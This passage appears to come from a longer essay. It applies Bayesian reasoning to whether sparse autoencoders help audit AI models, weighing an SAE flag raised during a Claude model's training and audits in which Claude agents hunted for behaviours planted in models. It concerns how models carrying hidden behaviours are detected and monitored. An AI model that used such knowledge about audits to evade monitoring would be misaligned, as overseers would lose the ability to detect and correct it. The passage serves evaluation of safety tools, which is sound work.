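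The second piece of evidence bears on release decisions. During the training of Claude Mythos Preview, an SAE flagged a transcript that led Anthropic's staff to a missing file-deletion tool. This doesn't meet the threshold, because Anthropic didn't report a changed release decision or test a simpler monitor on the same transcripts. It still weakly supports the claim. If such a case has a 60 percent chance of occurring when the claim is true and a 50 percent chance when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 1.2, which raises the odds to 0.36 to 1, or a probability of 26 percent.

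Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audits also found no reliable benefit from SAEs. This doesn't justify multiplying the probability by 0.6 again, which would lower it to 18 percent, because the two studies aren't independent. Both used Claude agents to look for planted behaviours, and they share a co-author, Samuel Marks. If such agents are bad at reading SAE output, both studies would get poor results for SAEs for the same reason.

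The size of the second update depends on how likely the second poor result was, given the first. Suppose that probability is 75 percent if the claim is true and 90 percent if it is false. The likelihood ratio is then 0.83 instead of 0.6, and the odds fall to 0.3 to 1, or 23 percent. The second study lowers the probability by about 3 points instead of 9. This calculation leaves out the 2025 comparisons in which dictionaries lost to probes and other simple methods, which would lower the probability further.

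Favorable evidence can also be double-counted. A clear win for dictionaries in a blinded audit of a frontier model would multiply the odds by 4 and raise the probability from 23 to 55 percent. If the developer then delayed the model's release because of that audit, multiplying by another 5 would give 86 percent, but would mostly count the same discovery twice. The delay would add some information, since it would show that the developer trusted the finding enough to act on it, so a multiplier of 1.5 would be more reasonable and would give 64 percent.
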